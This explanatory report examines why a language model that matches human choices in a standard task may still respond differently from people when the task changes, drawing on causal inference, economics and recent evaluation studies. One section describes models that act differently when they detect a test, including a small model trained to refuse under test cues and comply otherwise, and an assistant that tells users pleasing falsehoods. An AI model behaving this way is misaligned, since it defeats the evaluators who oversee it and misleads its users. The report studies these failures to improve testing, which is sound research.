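# Matching human behavior by default and matching how people respond to change: what AI evaluations show

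## What it means to match people by default and to match how they change

Researchers often test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on tasks that psychologists and economists designed for people. A model plays a bargaining game, fills in an opinion survey or judges a moral dilemma, and researchers check how close its answers come to human ones. The model may give the same answers as people in the standard version of the task. It may also change its answers as people do when the task changes, for instance when cheating pays more or a question is reworded. Simple algebra is enough to show that neither kind of match guarantees the other. Much published testing covers only the standard version.

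The vocabulary for keeping the two apart comes from experimental science. The baseline is the standard version of a task, with nothing changed, together with the behavior that goes with it. An intervention is a deliberate change to one feature of the situation, such as the wording, a payoff or who the partner is. The treatment effect is the average outcome with the intervention minus the average outcome without it:

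Δ = E[Y | m = 1] − E[Y | m = 0]

Here Y is the outcome, E stands for the average, and m is 1 with the intervention and 0 without it. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to people and to models in 30 social experiments, so the human and model effects can be compared in each one. The versions with and without the intervention have only one planned difference, but anything that follows from that difference may also vary. For example, a heavier penalty also changes what players expect to earn, and holding those expectations fixed would block the effect under study.

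Economists use the older term "comparative statics" for how a choice shifts, in direction and size, when one condition changes. Much economic theory makes predictions of this kind. For example, a theory may predict that people cooperate less when the reward for cheating rises, without predicting how many cooperate to begin with.

A comparison of effects also needs a human arm, a group of people in the study who face the same versions of the task as the model. Many comparisons lack one. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, tabulated fifteen studies of models in strategic games and found that the human figures often came from earlier literature rather than from people in the same experiment. Two entries in the table have no human arm at all. A borrowed figure may be adequate for a rough comparison of averages, but it is much weaker for comparing effects, because the earlier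 experimenters may have paid different stakes or recruited a different population. They may also never have run the intervention, in which case there is no human effect to compare with.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. People and a model play a game in which each player can cooperate or cheat. In a second version, cheating earns a higher reward.

| | Baseline: share cooperating | Higher reward for cheating | Treatment effect |
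|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 25% | −15 points |
| Model | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Gap (model minus people) | 0 points | 30 points | 30 points |

The gap under the intervention always equals the baseline gap plus the difference between the two effects. In the last row, that is 0 + (15 − (−15)) = 30. A tester who ran only the baseline would measure only the first term, 0, and would report a perfect match.

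A model can also match how people change without matching their baseline. Suppose another model cooperates 60% of the time at baseline and 45% of the time when cheating pays more. It is 20 points too cooperative in both versions, but its effect of −15 points is the same as the human one. Someone deciding whether to change the reward could rely on this model, but someone who needs to know how many people will cooperate should not. In one study in Teo's table, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, a game of this type, against 37% for people, but those two figures don't show how either would react to a change in the payoffs.

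### How responses can differ

The simplest way a model can fail to match how people change is by not changing at all. Zheng and colleagues construct a case in which people and a model hold identical beliefs. Each has a 1/4 probability of thinking cooperation is beneficial before an intervention and a 3/4 probability after it. The people cooperate only when they think it is beneficial, so their cooperation rate rises from 1/4 to 3/4. The model cooperates every time, out of a habit learned in training, so its rate stays at 1. The intervention therefore has an effect of one half on people and zero on the model.

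A model's responses can also change in the right direction but by the wrong amount. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons, one covering 156 experiments in psychology and management and the other 70 survey experiments. In both, the models' effects correlated moderately to highly with the human effects but were too large. Inflated effects could still help a researcher rank several interventions, but they would mislead anyone weighing the benefit of one intervention against its cost.

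In a sign reversal, as in the invented game, the same intervention moves people one way and the model the other. Zheng and colleagues had eight models play the participants in their 30 experiments, and between 21% and 35% of each model's results ran opposite to the human finding. Some of those reversals are probably noise. The scoring treats a result as "null" only if the effect is zero to about ten decimal places, so a model that does not really respond to the intervention will still be scored as "aligned" or "reversed" if its average shifts slightly by chance.

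Finally, a model may respond to something people ignore. In the comparison of 156 experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, models produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in the human samples. A human study can miss a real effect by having too few participants, however, so a non-significant result does not prove that people ignored the change. Zheng and colleagues' set cannot reveal this problem because they label the human effect in every experiment as either positive or negative, which leaves no case where the correct response is no change. Their score also ignores effect size, so an effect in the right direction counts as a success even if it is five times too large.

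### Acting, playing a part and forecasting

The conclusions a comparison can support depend on what the researchers asked the model to do. Studies use models in three roles and often mix these roles.

A model acts for itself when the prompt puts it in a situation and asks for its choice, without describing anyone else. The result is evidence about the model's propensity, meaning how often it takes a given kind of action in given circumstances, rather than whether it can. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws the same distinction, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) counts biases, stylistic preferences and value alignment as propensities. A claim that a model cheats more when the reward for cheating is larger depends on the model acting for itself, but doesn't require it to resemble people. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) built a tool for rerunning published human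 studies with models, and point out in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* that when AI behavior is itself the subject, a departure from the human result is as informative as agreement.

A simulated participant is a language model prompted to answer as a described person would, say a 45-year-old woman with a college degree. Researchers use simulated participants to learn about people, so they have to show that the answers resemble human ones. They often do this through statistical realism, which is how closely the simulated answers reproduce the averages, spread and group differences of human answers. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) explains that this may not be enough, because realism measures how well the simulation matches the associations among answers, while a treatment effect depends on the change an intervention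 causes.

Hullman and colleagues distinguish between using simulated participants for exploratory research and using them for confirmatory research. Simulated participants can expose a confusing instruction or help a researcher choose which of several designs to try on people. They cannot confirm a hypothesis about people by themselves, because agreement with human behavior in one setting does not rule out systematic error in another. Some researchers have made this kind of generalization, arguing that models which reproduce human effects in trust games can be used to study human trust more broadly. Hullman and colleagues say confirmation requires new human data and a statistical correction for the difference between simulated and real answers.

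In the forecasting role, the model reads a description of an experiment and predicts the result without taking part. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models documents in which economists had set out their studies in advance, then checked the predictions against results that became public only after the models' training data ended. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. On the most recent part of it, 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, against 0.040 for a zero reference that always predicts no effect. This is good evidence that the model can anticipate how people will respond, but it doesn't show how the model would respond in their place.

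Zheng and colleagues tested that separation by having models forecast the results of 30 experiments and also play the participants in them. Their score is the share of results in the human direction minus the share in the opposite direction, so 1 is perfect and −1 is wrong every time. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 when it forecast the direction of the effect and 0.453 when it played the participants. All eight models scored higher at forecasting than at playing participants. When the researchers gave GLM-5.3's forecasts to the participants it was playing, its score rose only to 0.520, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

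The role may not explain the whole gap. A forecast took a single question, whereas the simulations had several participants respond to one another, often over many rounds, so errors can build up. The gap was small in the social psychology experiments (0.521 for forecasting, 0.508 for simulation) but large in those on networks and communication (0.596 and 0.011). The experiments also derive from classic studies, which a model may remember when it forecasts. Vivalt's use of new results guards against that.

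In practice, it is easy to mix the roles of participant and predictor. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) describes prompts that asked models both to act as participants and to predict what the participant would choose. Some instructions simply told the model it was a participant in a study, while others went as far as explicitly telling it to be susceptible to cognitive biases. If a model shows a bias after being told to, it may only be following the instruction, which makes it hard to treat the result as evidence of the model's own tendencies or as a prediction about people.

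### Alignment evaluations and fixed scenarios

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves in line with the values and instructions its developers or users intend, such as by staying honest under pressure or declining to help with something harmful. It normally examines the model acting for itself. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which covers 24 models in 904 scenarios, takes the view that a model's values show in what it does when a situation tests them, not in what it says they are.

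Most of the influential tests are less demanding. According to *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), they score what a model produces under fixed inputs, such as whether an answer is true, whether it follows the instructions, or which of two answers a judge prefers. The paper writes the behavior of a system in use as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the software and prompts around it, and C is the setting, including who the users are. For example, two medical assistants might use the same model, but one answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other is instructed to ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before recommending anything. Because M is the same for both, a test of the model alone cannot detect this difference in behavior. A score under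 fixed inputs is in effect a baseline score, with S and C held at one value.

Testing this way is practical because every model gets the same questions, the answer key can be reused, and the scores fit on a leaderboard. *Pressure Reveals Character* adds that varied scenarios are difficult to generate at scale. Testing responses to change takes even more work, since it requires at least two versions of each scenario, and human participants for both if the comparison is with human behavior.

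Research on moral judgment provides the clearest figures on how common fixed scenarios are. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models. Of these, 66 (96%) used static test cases, which do not change during the evaluation, and 37 (54%) used artificial dilemmas such as trolley problems, in which someone must choose who comes to harm. All but one scored the model's verdicts, and 52 (75%) compared those verdicts with a reference standard, which ranged from crowd workers' answers to expert judgment. Almost all the cases came with the morally relevant facts already picked out, which Snoswell and colleagues liken to doing 99% of the work for the model.

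A static set can still contain interventions. The largest in the survey has more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem, and a researcher could compare a model's answers across variants, then compare the change with the change in people's answers. The survey gives no count of papers that did this, but it does count papers with related tests. In 45 papers (65%), researchers addressed the effect of a scenario's wording and presentation on the answer, many by varying the order of questions or the prompt as a control. In 23 (33%), they tested whether models weigh the morally relevant features of a case, some only by observing how verdicts shifted between versions of a scenario. In 28 (41%), they checked whether verdicts stayed consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions. A consistent model may still not respond as people do, since people may well change their verdict between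 two cases that a researcher has classed as similar.

Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a model's verdicts stay within the range of reasonable views, and whether it can justify them, than simply add more comparisons with human verdicts. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most moral problems of any complexity, and that no way of averaging their answers produces a true answer to score models against. The same doubt applies to treatment effects, where the human response may not be the right target either.

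## Why the same default behavior can go with opposite responses

Testing a model under fixed inputs measures its behavior at only one point, and any number of response curves can pass through that point. Let x be the size of an intervention, with x = 0 at baseline. Suppose people's average behavior is a + bx and a model's is a − bx. Both averages equal a at x = 0, but they differ by 2bx at any other value. Raising x from 0 to 1 changes people's average by b and the model's by −b. The invented cheating game in the previous section has this form, with a = 40% and b = −15 points.

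A tester could collect a million answers at x = 0 and estimate a to several decimal places, but the answers would carry no information about b, because b drops out of both formulas at that point. The same problem arises with any two curves that cross at x = 0, not just straight lines.

Observing people and the model across many ordinary situations, in which x varies without anyone setting it, can show whether they respond differently. This works for the two lines because, apart from noise, one observation where x isn't zero separates them. But it can fail when something unrecorded influences both the situation and the behavior.

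### Matching records with opposite effects

In an invented example, human staff at a shop handle half of the refund requests and a model handles the other half. For every request, the shop records whether the customer quoted the refund policy (X = 1 if so) and whether the customer got the refund (Y = 1 if so). Half of the customers quote the policy.

The staff respond to the quotation itself. They grant 70% of requests that quote the policy and 30% of those that don't.

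The model responds mainly to something the shop does not record, namely whether the customer has a receipt (U = 1 if so). Half of the customers have one. Of those with a receipt, 90% quote the policy, against 10% of those without. The model grants refunds at these rates:

| | Quotes the policy | Does not quote it |
|---|---|---|
| Has a receipt | 77% | 93% |
| Has no receipt | 7% | 23% |

Among customers who quote the policy, 90% have a receipt, so the model grants 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.693 + 0.007 = 0.70 of their requests. Among those who don't quote it, only 10% have a receipt, and the rate is 0.1 × 0.93 + 0.9 × 0.23 = 0.093 + 0.207 = 0.30. These are exactly the staff's rates. Since half of all customers quote the policy in both cases, the complete records also agree:

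| | Staff | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted, refunded | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 |
| Quoted, refused | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 |
| Not quoted, refunded | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 |
| Not quoted, refused | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 |

Now the shop intervenes by printing the policy on every request form, so that X = 1 for everyone, and compares this with a form that removes any quotation. The staff's refund rate is 0.70 with the quotation and 0.30 without it, an effect of +0.40. Quoting the policy no longer goes along with having a receipt, and half of the customers have one under either form. The model's refund rate is therefore 0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.42 with the quotation and 0.5 × 0.93 + 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.58 without it, an effect of −0.16. No analysis of the original records could have revealed that the two effects have opposite signs, however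 many requests the records covered.

A tester who writes the prompts can easily avoid this problem for the model by setting X directly. The problem matters more for logs of ordinary use and for the human data in a comparison, where researchers often have only records.

### The causal hierarchy

The refund example illustrates a general result. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three layers, called seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers how often Y occurs when X does, doing covers how often Y would occur if someone made X happen, and imagining covers what would have happened in a particular case had X been different. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that answers at one layer almost never settle all the questions at the next. "Almost never" here means that a causal system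 drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

The result for the step from observation to intervention has no exceptions, so every causal system has a counterpart that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. When the observed variables depend on one another, the counterpart can reproduce the pattern by letting a single hidden variable drive all of them, much as receipts account for most of the pattern in the shop example. When the observed variables are independent, one can still causally depend on another without the dependence appearing in the observations.

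One of their examples has a hidden dependence of this sort. Each patient has two fair coins. In the first system, one coin determines who gets a treatment, the other determines who recovers, and the treatment does nothing. In the second system, patients get the treatment when their coins match, and they recover if the first coin is heads. The treatment would also rescue anyone with tails on the first coin and heads on the second, but they never get it because their coins don't match. Both systems produce all four combinations of treatment and recovery equally often. If a doctor treats everyone, recovery stays at 50% in the first system and rises to 75% in the second. A model can likewise have a tendency that ordinary use never triggers.

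Bareinboim and colleagues note that causal inference from observations is still possible under the theorem, but it requires assumptions. For instance, if the shop recorded receipts and could assume that nothing else influenced both the quotation and the refund, it could compare customers within each row of the table and find the −0.16. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies a small deterministic version of the problem, in which two systems share a history but diverge under intervention, and measures how far one has to move from the observed data to separate them. It also makes explicit that the answer depends on which interventions one allows, so a claim that two systems "respond alike" must specify which changes it covers.

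### Two precedents from economics

Economists met this problem long before language models. By the 1970s, large statistical models were forecasting the economy well over short periods, and officials also used them to compare policies. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that success at forecasting was no evidence that the policy comparisons were accurate. The models had the form

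yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x includes the policy, ε is random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimated from past data. Using the formula to compare policies assumes that θ stays put when x changes. But θ summarizes the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect to happen, and a new policy can change what they expect.

Lucas illustrates this with consumer spending. He uses Milton Friedman's theory that people spend a share k of the income they regard as permanent, while their actual income also has temporary ups and downs. In the data, each extra dollar of actual income then goes with k × V/(V + T) dollars of extra spending on average, where V is the variance of permanent income and T the variance of the temporary part. With invented values of k = 0.9, V = 3 and T = 1, that is 0.675 dollars. If the government starts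 making irregular one-off payments that raise T to 3, the figure falls to 0.45, although people still spend the same share of their permanent income. An economist who kept using the old figure would overstate the link between income and spending by half.

Lucas's argument is relevant to baseline matches because the old figure was correct for the old policy. A simulated participant that reproduces people's past answers perfectly could fail in the same way once the conditions behind those answers change. How often this happens is a separate question, and some econometricians have found little evidence that Lucas's mechanism explains actual forecasting failures.

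*Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) reports laboratory results for a series of games, each played in two versions. The Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone, predicts people's behavior well in one version but fails when the payoffs change. The theory stands in for people here, as a language model does in the evaluations in this report, and matches them at only one setting.

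In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number of cents between 180 and 300. Both receive the lower number, and the player who named the higher one also pays a penalty R to the other. If R is more than 1, a player always gains by undercutting the other by one cent, so the equilibrium is 180 at any such penalty. With R = 180, close to 80% of the 50 participants chose the equilibrium, and the average claim was 201. With R = 5, about the same share chose 300, and the average was 280. The average claim therefore changed by 79 cents out of a possible 120, although theory predicts no change. The penalty also had an effect when people played a similar game repeatedly, so inexperience does not explain the result.

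The initial fit is even closer in matching pennies. The row player chooses Top or Bottom, the column player chooses Left or Right, and one wins what the other loses. Goeree and Holt changed only the row player's payoff for Top and Left. In equilibrium, each player mixes choices to make the other indifferent, so the row player's mix depends only on the column player's payoffs, which did not change.

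| Row player's payoff at Top and Left | Row chooses Top: theory | Row chooses Top: people | Column chooses Left: theory | Column chooses Left: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents (symmetric) | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

In the symmetric game, the theory's predictions are within two percentage points of both players' choices. After the change, it misses the row players' choices by more than 40 points in each direction, though it still predicts the column players' choices fairly well. Goeree and Holt suggest that in some of these games the equilibrium predicts behavior only by coincidence, for example where symmetry makes errors in either direction equally costly. A symmetric baseline is then a poor test of the theory, because people who reason as it assumes and people who guess would both split their choices evenly.

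Goeree and Holt set out to present contrasts, so we can't use their games to estimate how often a good baseline fit fails when the game changes. A particular theory that looked correct at one setting failed at the other, but this is no reason to give up on prediction. They report that models which allow for noisy decisions and limited reasoning about others generally fit both versions.

### Goals that fit the same behavior

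Alignment researchers often want to know a model's aim because it would determine how the model acts when circumstances change. Behavior alone does not reveal that aim, because many reward functions can explain the same behavior, as Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out in early work on inferring goals from observed choices. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every action equally good. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) dropped the assumption that the agent is rational, which makes the problem worse. An agent that always picks the best option by some standard makes the same choices as one that always picks the worst option by the opposite standard.

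These two kinds of ambiguity affect predictions of responses differently. Armstrong and Mindermann's pair act identically in every situation, so a tester who cares only about behavior can ignore the difference. The ambiguity is harmful when two goals produce the same behavior in the tested situations but different behavior elsewhere. An assistant whose goal is accuracy and one whose goal is approval will both give accurate answers as long as users reward accuracy, but their answers will differ when a user would rather hear something false.

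Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this concern into a formal argument about alignment tests. In his setup, a hypothesis about a model's alignment specifies how it acts after every possible history of interaction. The model may also pick up a signal that correlates with being tested, such as the format of the prompt. The argument makes three assumptions:

- The tester observes behavior on a finite set of histories.
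- The hypotheses under consideration include some in which the model's behavior depends on the signal.
- At least two of the hypotheses imply the same behavior on every tested history and different behavior on others.

The test therefore cannot distinguish those two hypotheses. Every result the tester could see has the same probability under both, so no way of scoring the results will favor the correct one, and running the same test more times won't help.

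The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. It leaves open whether such pairs of hypotheses are realistic, and Santos-Grueiro offers a simulation and a trained model as evidence that they can exist. In the simulation, agents cross a grid that contains lava. Every test layout has visible guardrails, but only half of the layouts in use do. One agent always avoids the lava, and another takes a risky shortcut when guardrails are scarce. With 100,000 runs for each agent in each setting, the careful agent failed in 0.009% of test runs and the shortcut-taker in 0.008%. In use, their failure rates were 0.024% and 48.381%.

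He then trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to output a label meaning "refuse" when an introductory instruction indicated a test and one meaning "comply" when it indicated ordinary use. With the exact instructions from training, it chose correctly every time on new prompts. With reworded instructions, it chose correctly in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. So a model can get perfect test results and still behave differently in ordinary use, but this one had learned to react to particular wording rather than to recognize tests in general. Because it was deliberately trained to behave this way, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces the same thing.

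A tester who removed the guardrails from some of the test layouts would have caught the shortcut-taker. The argument is strongest against a fixed test and weakens as the tester varies the cues that a model might rely on, though no finite test covers everything. Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit that helps the tester. It depends on I, a measure of how much a model's observations reveal about whether it is in a test or in use, when the two are equally likely. The model's overall pattern of actions can differ between the two settings by at most √(2I). When the observations reveal nothing, I is zero and the patterns must be the same. Even a small leak of I = 0.02 (in natural units) allows a difference of up to 20 percentage points.

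### When a model's answers can stand in for people's

A baseline match can mislead, but medical statistics has a theory of when a substitute measurement can be trusted. Trials of a heart drug may measure blood pressure as a "surrogate endpoint" in place of heart attacks, which take years to accumulate. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) treats a model's answer as a surrogate for a person's. An A/B test is a randomized comparison of two versions of something, such as a web page.

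They assume that researchers have some human data in which both the model's answer and the human outcome are available. From these data the researchers estimate a calibration function, which gives the average human outcome for each model answer and each set of background traits. They then run the new comparison on the model alone, convert its answers with the function, and take the difference between the two versions. The result equals the human treatment effect under two conditions:

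- **Surrogacy.** Once we know the model's answer and the person's traits, knowing which version the person saw tells us nothing more about the human outcome.
- **Comparability.** The relation between model answers and human outcomes is the same in the human data and in the new comparison, and the human data cover the range of answers that the new comparison produces.

Neither condition requires the model to match people at baseline. Suppose the average human outcome is 0.1 + 0.5 times the model's answer, and an intervention raises the model's average answer from 0.4 to 0.6. The human average then goes from 0.3 to 0.4. The model's average is too high with and without the intervention, and its effect is twice the human one, but calibration gives the correct effect of 0.1. Even a model that moves in the opposite direction from people could be usable if it did so consistently and the calibration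 function sloped downward.

A perfect baseline match does not guarantee surrogacy. Surrogacy fails if an intervention affects people in a way that is not reflected in the model's answers. For example, a new page might annoy people by loading slowly, but a model given only the page's text would have no information about the delay.

Persson and colleagues apply this to the way companies might train such models. Training on logs of user behavior, without any record of experimental changes, should bring the model's answers closer to what users ordinarily do. But it does little to help the model predict what an intervention would change, so they expect surrogacy to still fail. Surrogacy is more likely to hold if the training data include past interventions, especially ones that resemble the new intervention. This argument comes from their framework, not from an experiment, but it describes how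 a model's baseline behavior could become more realistic without its predicted effects becoming more accurate.

They also tested the method on headline experiments from the website Upworthy. In 417 tests, Upworthy had randomly shown readers either a headline phrased as a question or one that wasn't. Questions lowered the share of readers who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, forecast click rates for the same headlines, and its forecasts implied a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the human effect. The two most flexible calibration methods gave drops of 0.079 and 0.072 points, about two thirds of the human effect. Persson and colleagues describe this as closing the gap, by which they mean that the remaining differences were small enough to be chance.

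Researchers can check surrogacy on past interventions by comparing the calibrated answers with the human average in each version. A mismatch is evidence against surrogacy, but a match doesn't guarantee that surrogacy will hold for a new intervention. In a simulation, Persson and colleagues calibrated on two old versions and then introduced a third that affected people in a way the surrogate didn't capture. The true effect was 0.72, and the estimate was 0.14 too low. The method therefore depends most on its assumptions for untried interventions, where replacing human participants would save the most.

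### What can make a baseline informative

Even given these results, baseline data can still support predictions about change when we know something else about the system. Suppose we know that the share of players who cooperate is 1/(1 + e^(λg)), where g is the gain from cheating and λ is how strongly players react to it. If 40% cooperate when g = 1, then e^λ must be 1.5. Doubling the gain gives 1/(1 + 1.5²) = 31%. Any model that follows this formula and matches people's 40% must also match their drop to 31%, so we don't need to run the game with the doubled gain to find out.

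The formula alone rules out both a model that cooperates 40% of the time whatever the payoff and one that cooperates more as the payoff from cheating rises. Economists have decades of experiments to justify such restrictions for people, but a language model would need its own evidence, which would have to come from changing the payoffs at some point. Once confirmed on a few interventions, the formula may extend to many others.

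Varying the baseline can also help. If researchers compare people and a model under ten ordinary payoffs rather than one, they will usually be able to tell if the model has the wrong slope. Larger variations make the difference much easier to detect. In the cheating game, the two lines are 30 points apart at x = 1 but 3 points apart at x = 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 38 independent answers each from people and the model at x = 1, and about 4,200 each at x = 0.1. As the refund example shows, natural variation can mislead at any sample size unless the researcher sets x or accounts for whatever else changes with it.

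A more ambitious reply is that a capable model must have learned how the world works to perform well, so its responses should not be arbitrary. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision, and they measure its regret, the amount by which its expected result falls short of the best achievable. The environment then shifts. Each shift either changes a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a constant or adding a set amount, or mixes several such changes at random. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain.

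If the agent has zero regret under all such shifts, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal structure of everything that affects its payoff, including variables nobody observes. The proof works by varying the mixture of shifts until the agent's best decision changes. The probabilities that link the variables can be calculated from the mixtures where this happens. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already had some treatment. To keep making good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

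The theorem holds for almost all environments where the agent's decision affects the payoff directly, without first changing the environment, and where at least some shifts change the best decision. According to the paper, the first condition can probably be removed, and agents robust to fewer shifts would probably have learned less complete causal knowledge.

The theorem doesn't justify baseline testing, though, because it assumes that the agent performs well under a huge range of interventions, which a baseline test doesn't observe. *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge, and proves that an agent concerned only with the immediate result can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world. An agent can therefore perform well on a narrow task with very little causal understanding.

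Richens and Everitt's theorem also concerns the causal structure of the environment, not of human decision-making. Two agents could understand a bargaining game equally well but respond differently to higher stakes because one cares more about fairness. The theorem assumes that the agent's payoff function is known, so we cannot use it to determine which agent resembles people. Causal knowledge that includes how people behave would help a model in the forecasting role, but not necessarily in the other two.

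### How little a baseline match says

A baseline match restricts the possible effects, because many outcomes have upper and lower limits. If 40% of people and 40% of a model's answers are cooperative at baseline, the effect on either must lie between −40 and +60 percentage points. If both baselines are 98%, neither can rise by more than 2 points, so any large disagreement must come from at least one of them falling. When both baselines are near a limit, interventions that push toward it are guaranteed to have similar effects, but mostly because there is little room for change.

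In the middle of the range, the proofs don't establish that a baseline match is weak evidence of how a model responds to change. That is a claim about probability, and the proofs show only that opposite responses are compatible with the same baseline, not that such pairs are common among real models. Suppose half of all models respond to some intervention as people do, and 60% of those models match people at baseline, compared with 40% of the others. A baseline match then raises the probability that a model responds as people do from 50% to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20) = 60%. If the match rates were 90% and 10% instead, the probability would rise to 90%, and a baseline match would be strong evidence.

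Researchers have to estimate those two percentages by comparing models with people on many interventions, because no theorem gives them. Comparisons with archives of randomized studies have found that baseline fit and accurate effects do not always occur together. Such an estimate would apply only to the kinds of models and interventions compared. Extending it to a new kind of intervention requires a further assumption, much like comparability in the surrogate framework.

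## Experiments on individual choices: changing stakes, rules and frames

Responses to change are simplest to compare in choices that one person makes alone, because no other player's behavior affects the result. Researchers have offered models gambles, paid tasks, stocks and consumer goods, then changed a rule, a payment or the wording. Models often gave humanlike answers in the standard version but reacted to the change in ways that people are not known to. Some changes did shift the models' answers in the same direction as people's, although the match was sometimes only partial.

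### Changing the rules of a gamble

The St. Petersburg game is a gambling puzzle about 300 years old. A player pays to enter, and someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars, so $2 for the first toss, $4 for the second and so on. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible toss adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = $1 to the expected value. The number of tosses has no limit, so the expected value is infinite. Even so, people usually offer only a small sum to play.

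Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play a gamble with an infinite expected value. They repeated the question at two temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) and took each model's median answer. At temperature 0.7, 26 of the 28 models named a finite amount, and the median was $10. At temperature 0, 25 models did, and the median was $20. When the prompt told the models to calculate the expected value first, 23 still made a finite bid, so not knowing that it is infinite doesn't fully explain their bids. On this evidence, most of the models' bids look like those of cautious people.

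Huang and colleagues then changed the game in four ways. In one version, the game ends after 20 tosses, and a player who has seen no heads by then wins 2²⁰ dollars. Each toss still adds $1 to the expected value, and the case with no heads adds (1/2²⁰) × 2²⁰ = $1, for a total of $21. They classed 26 of the 28 models as following this calculation at temperature 0.7, and 25 at temperature 0. The class also includes infinite and impossible bids, so the number that bid exactly $21 may be slightly lower.

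Stopping at 20 tosses can only make the game worse for the player. If heads comes up within 20 tosses, the prizes are the same. Otherwise, the short game pays 2²⁰ dollars and the full game pays at least 2²¹. Someone who would pay at most $10 for the full game should therefore not pay $21 for the short one. Many models must have done this at temperature 0.7, because half of them had bid $10 or less for the full game. Such bids are inconsistent regardless of how people bid. The models probably bid this way because the limit turns the question into an arithmetic problem with a definite answer, which they then give.

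It is less certain whether people would respond differently, because the study had no human participants. Huang and colleagues took the human pattern from earlier research, in which bids stayed low and did not simply follow the expected value. They counted a response as human-like only if the bid fell. But the chance of getting past 20 tosses is about one in a million, so a person might well bid $10 for both games, which would not count as human-like.

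The rise in bids is also clear at only one temperature. At temperature 0.7, the typical bid about doubled, from $10 to $21, but at temperature 0 it rose only from $20 to $21. The choice of models may also have contributed, because the researchers dropped several that could not work out the expected value of the original game, and those that remained were the most likely to arrive at $21.

The other three changes gave more mixed results:

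- **Repeated play.** The prompt gave the model $10,000 and 100 plays at a fixed fee, so it could afford at most $100 per play. Bad luck averages out over many plays, which is a reason to bid more than for a single play. But 13 models at temperature 0.7 and 15 at temperature 0 fell in the class that goes straight to the $100 limit.
- **Wealth.** The model had either $100 or $10,000 and could play once. At both temperatures, 5 models raised their bids moderately with more money, which the researchers counted as human-like. Another 13 went to an extreme, such as bidding everything they had, and the remaining 10 showed little or no consistent reaction.
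- **Occupation.** The model took the role of a farm-produce sorter, a nurse or a computer systems manager, jobs with average pay from about $37,000 to $235,000. Bids rose with income in 6 models at temperature 0.7 and 4 at temperature 0. Most of the others gave the same bid for different jobs or bids in no sensible order.

The repeated-play result is hard to interpret because the researchers compared it with a single play by someone who had $100, so wealth and the number of plays changed together. The evidence on occupations is weaker still because it rests on a general link between income and tolerance for financial risk. We don't know that nurses pay more than produce sorters for a coin game.

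Huang and colleagues also tried to make the models respond more like humans by adding "Imagine you are a human" to the question. With 28 models and four changes, they had 112 responses to classify. At temperature 0, the number of human-like responses rose from 13 to 27, but 73 responses stayed in the same non-human class as before. At temperature 0.7, the number rose only from 17 to 22.

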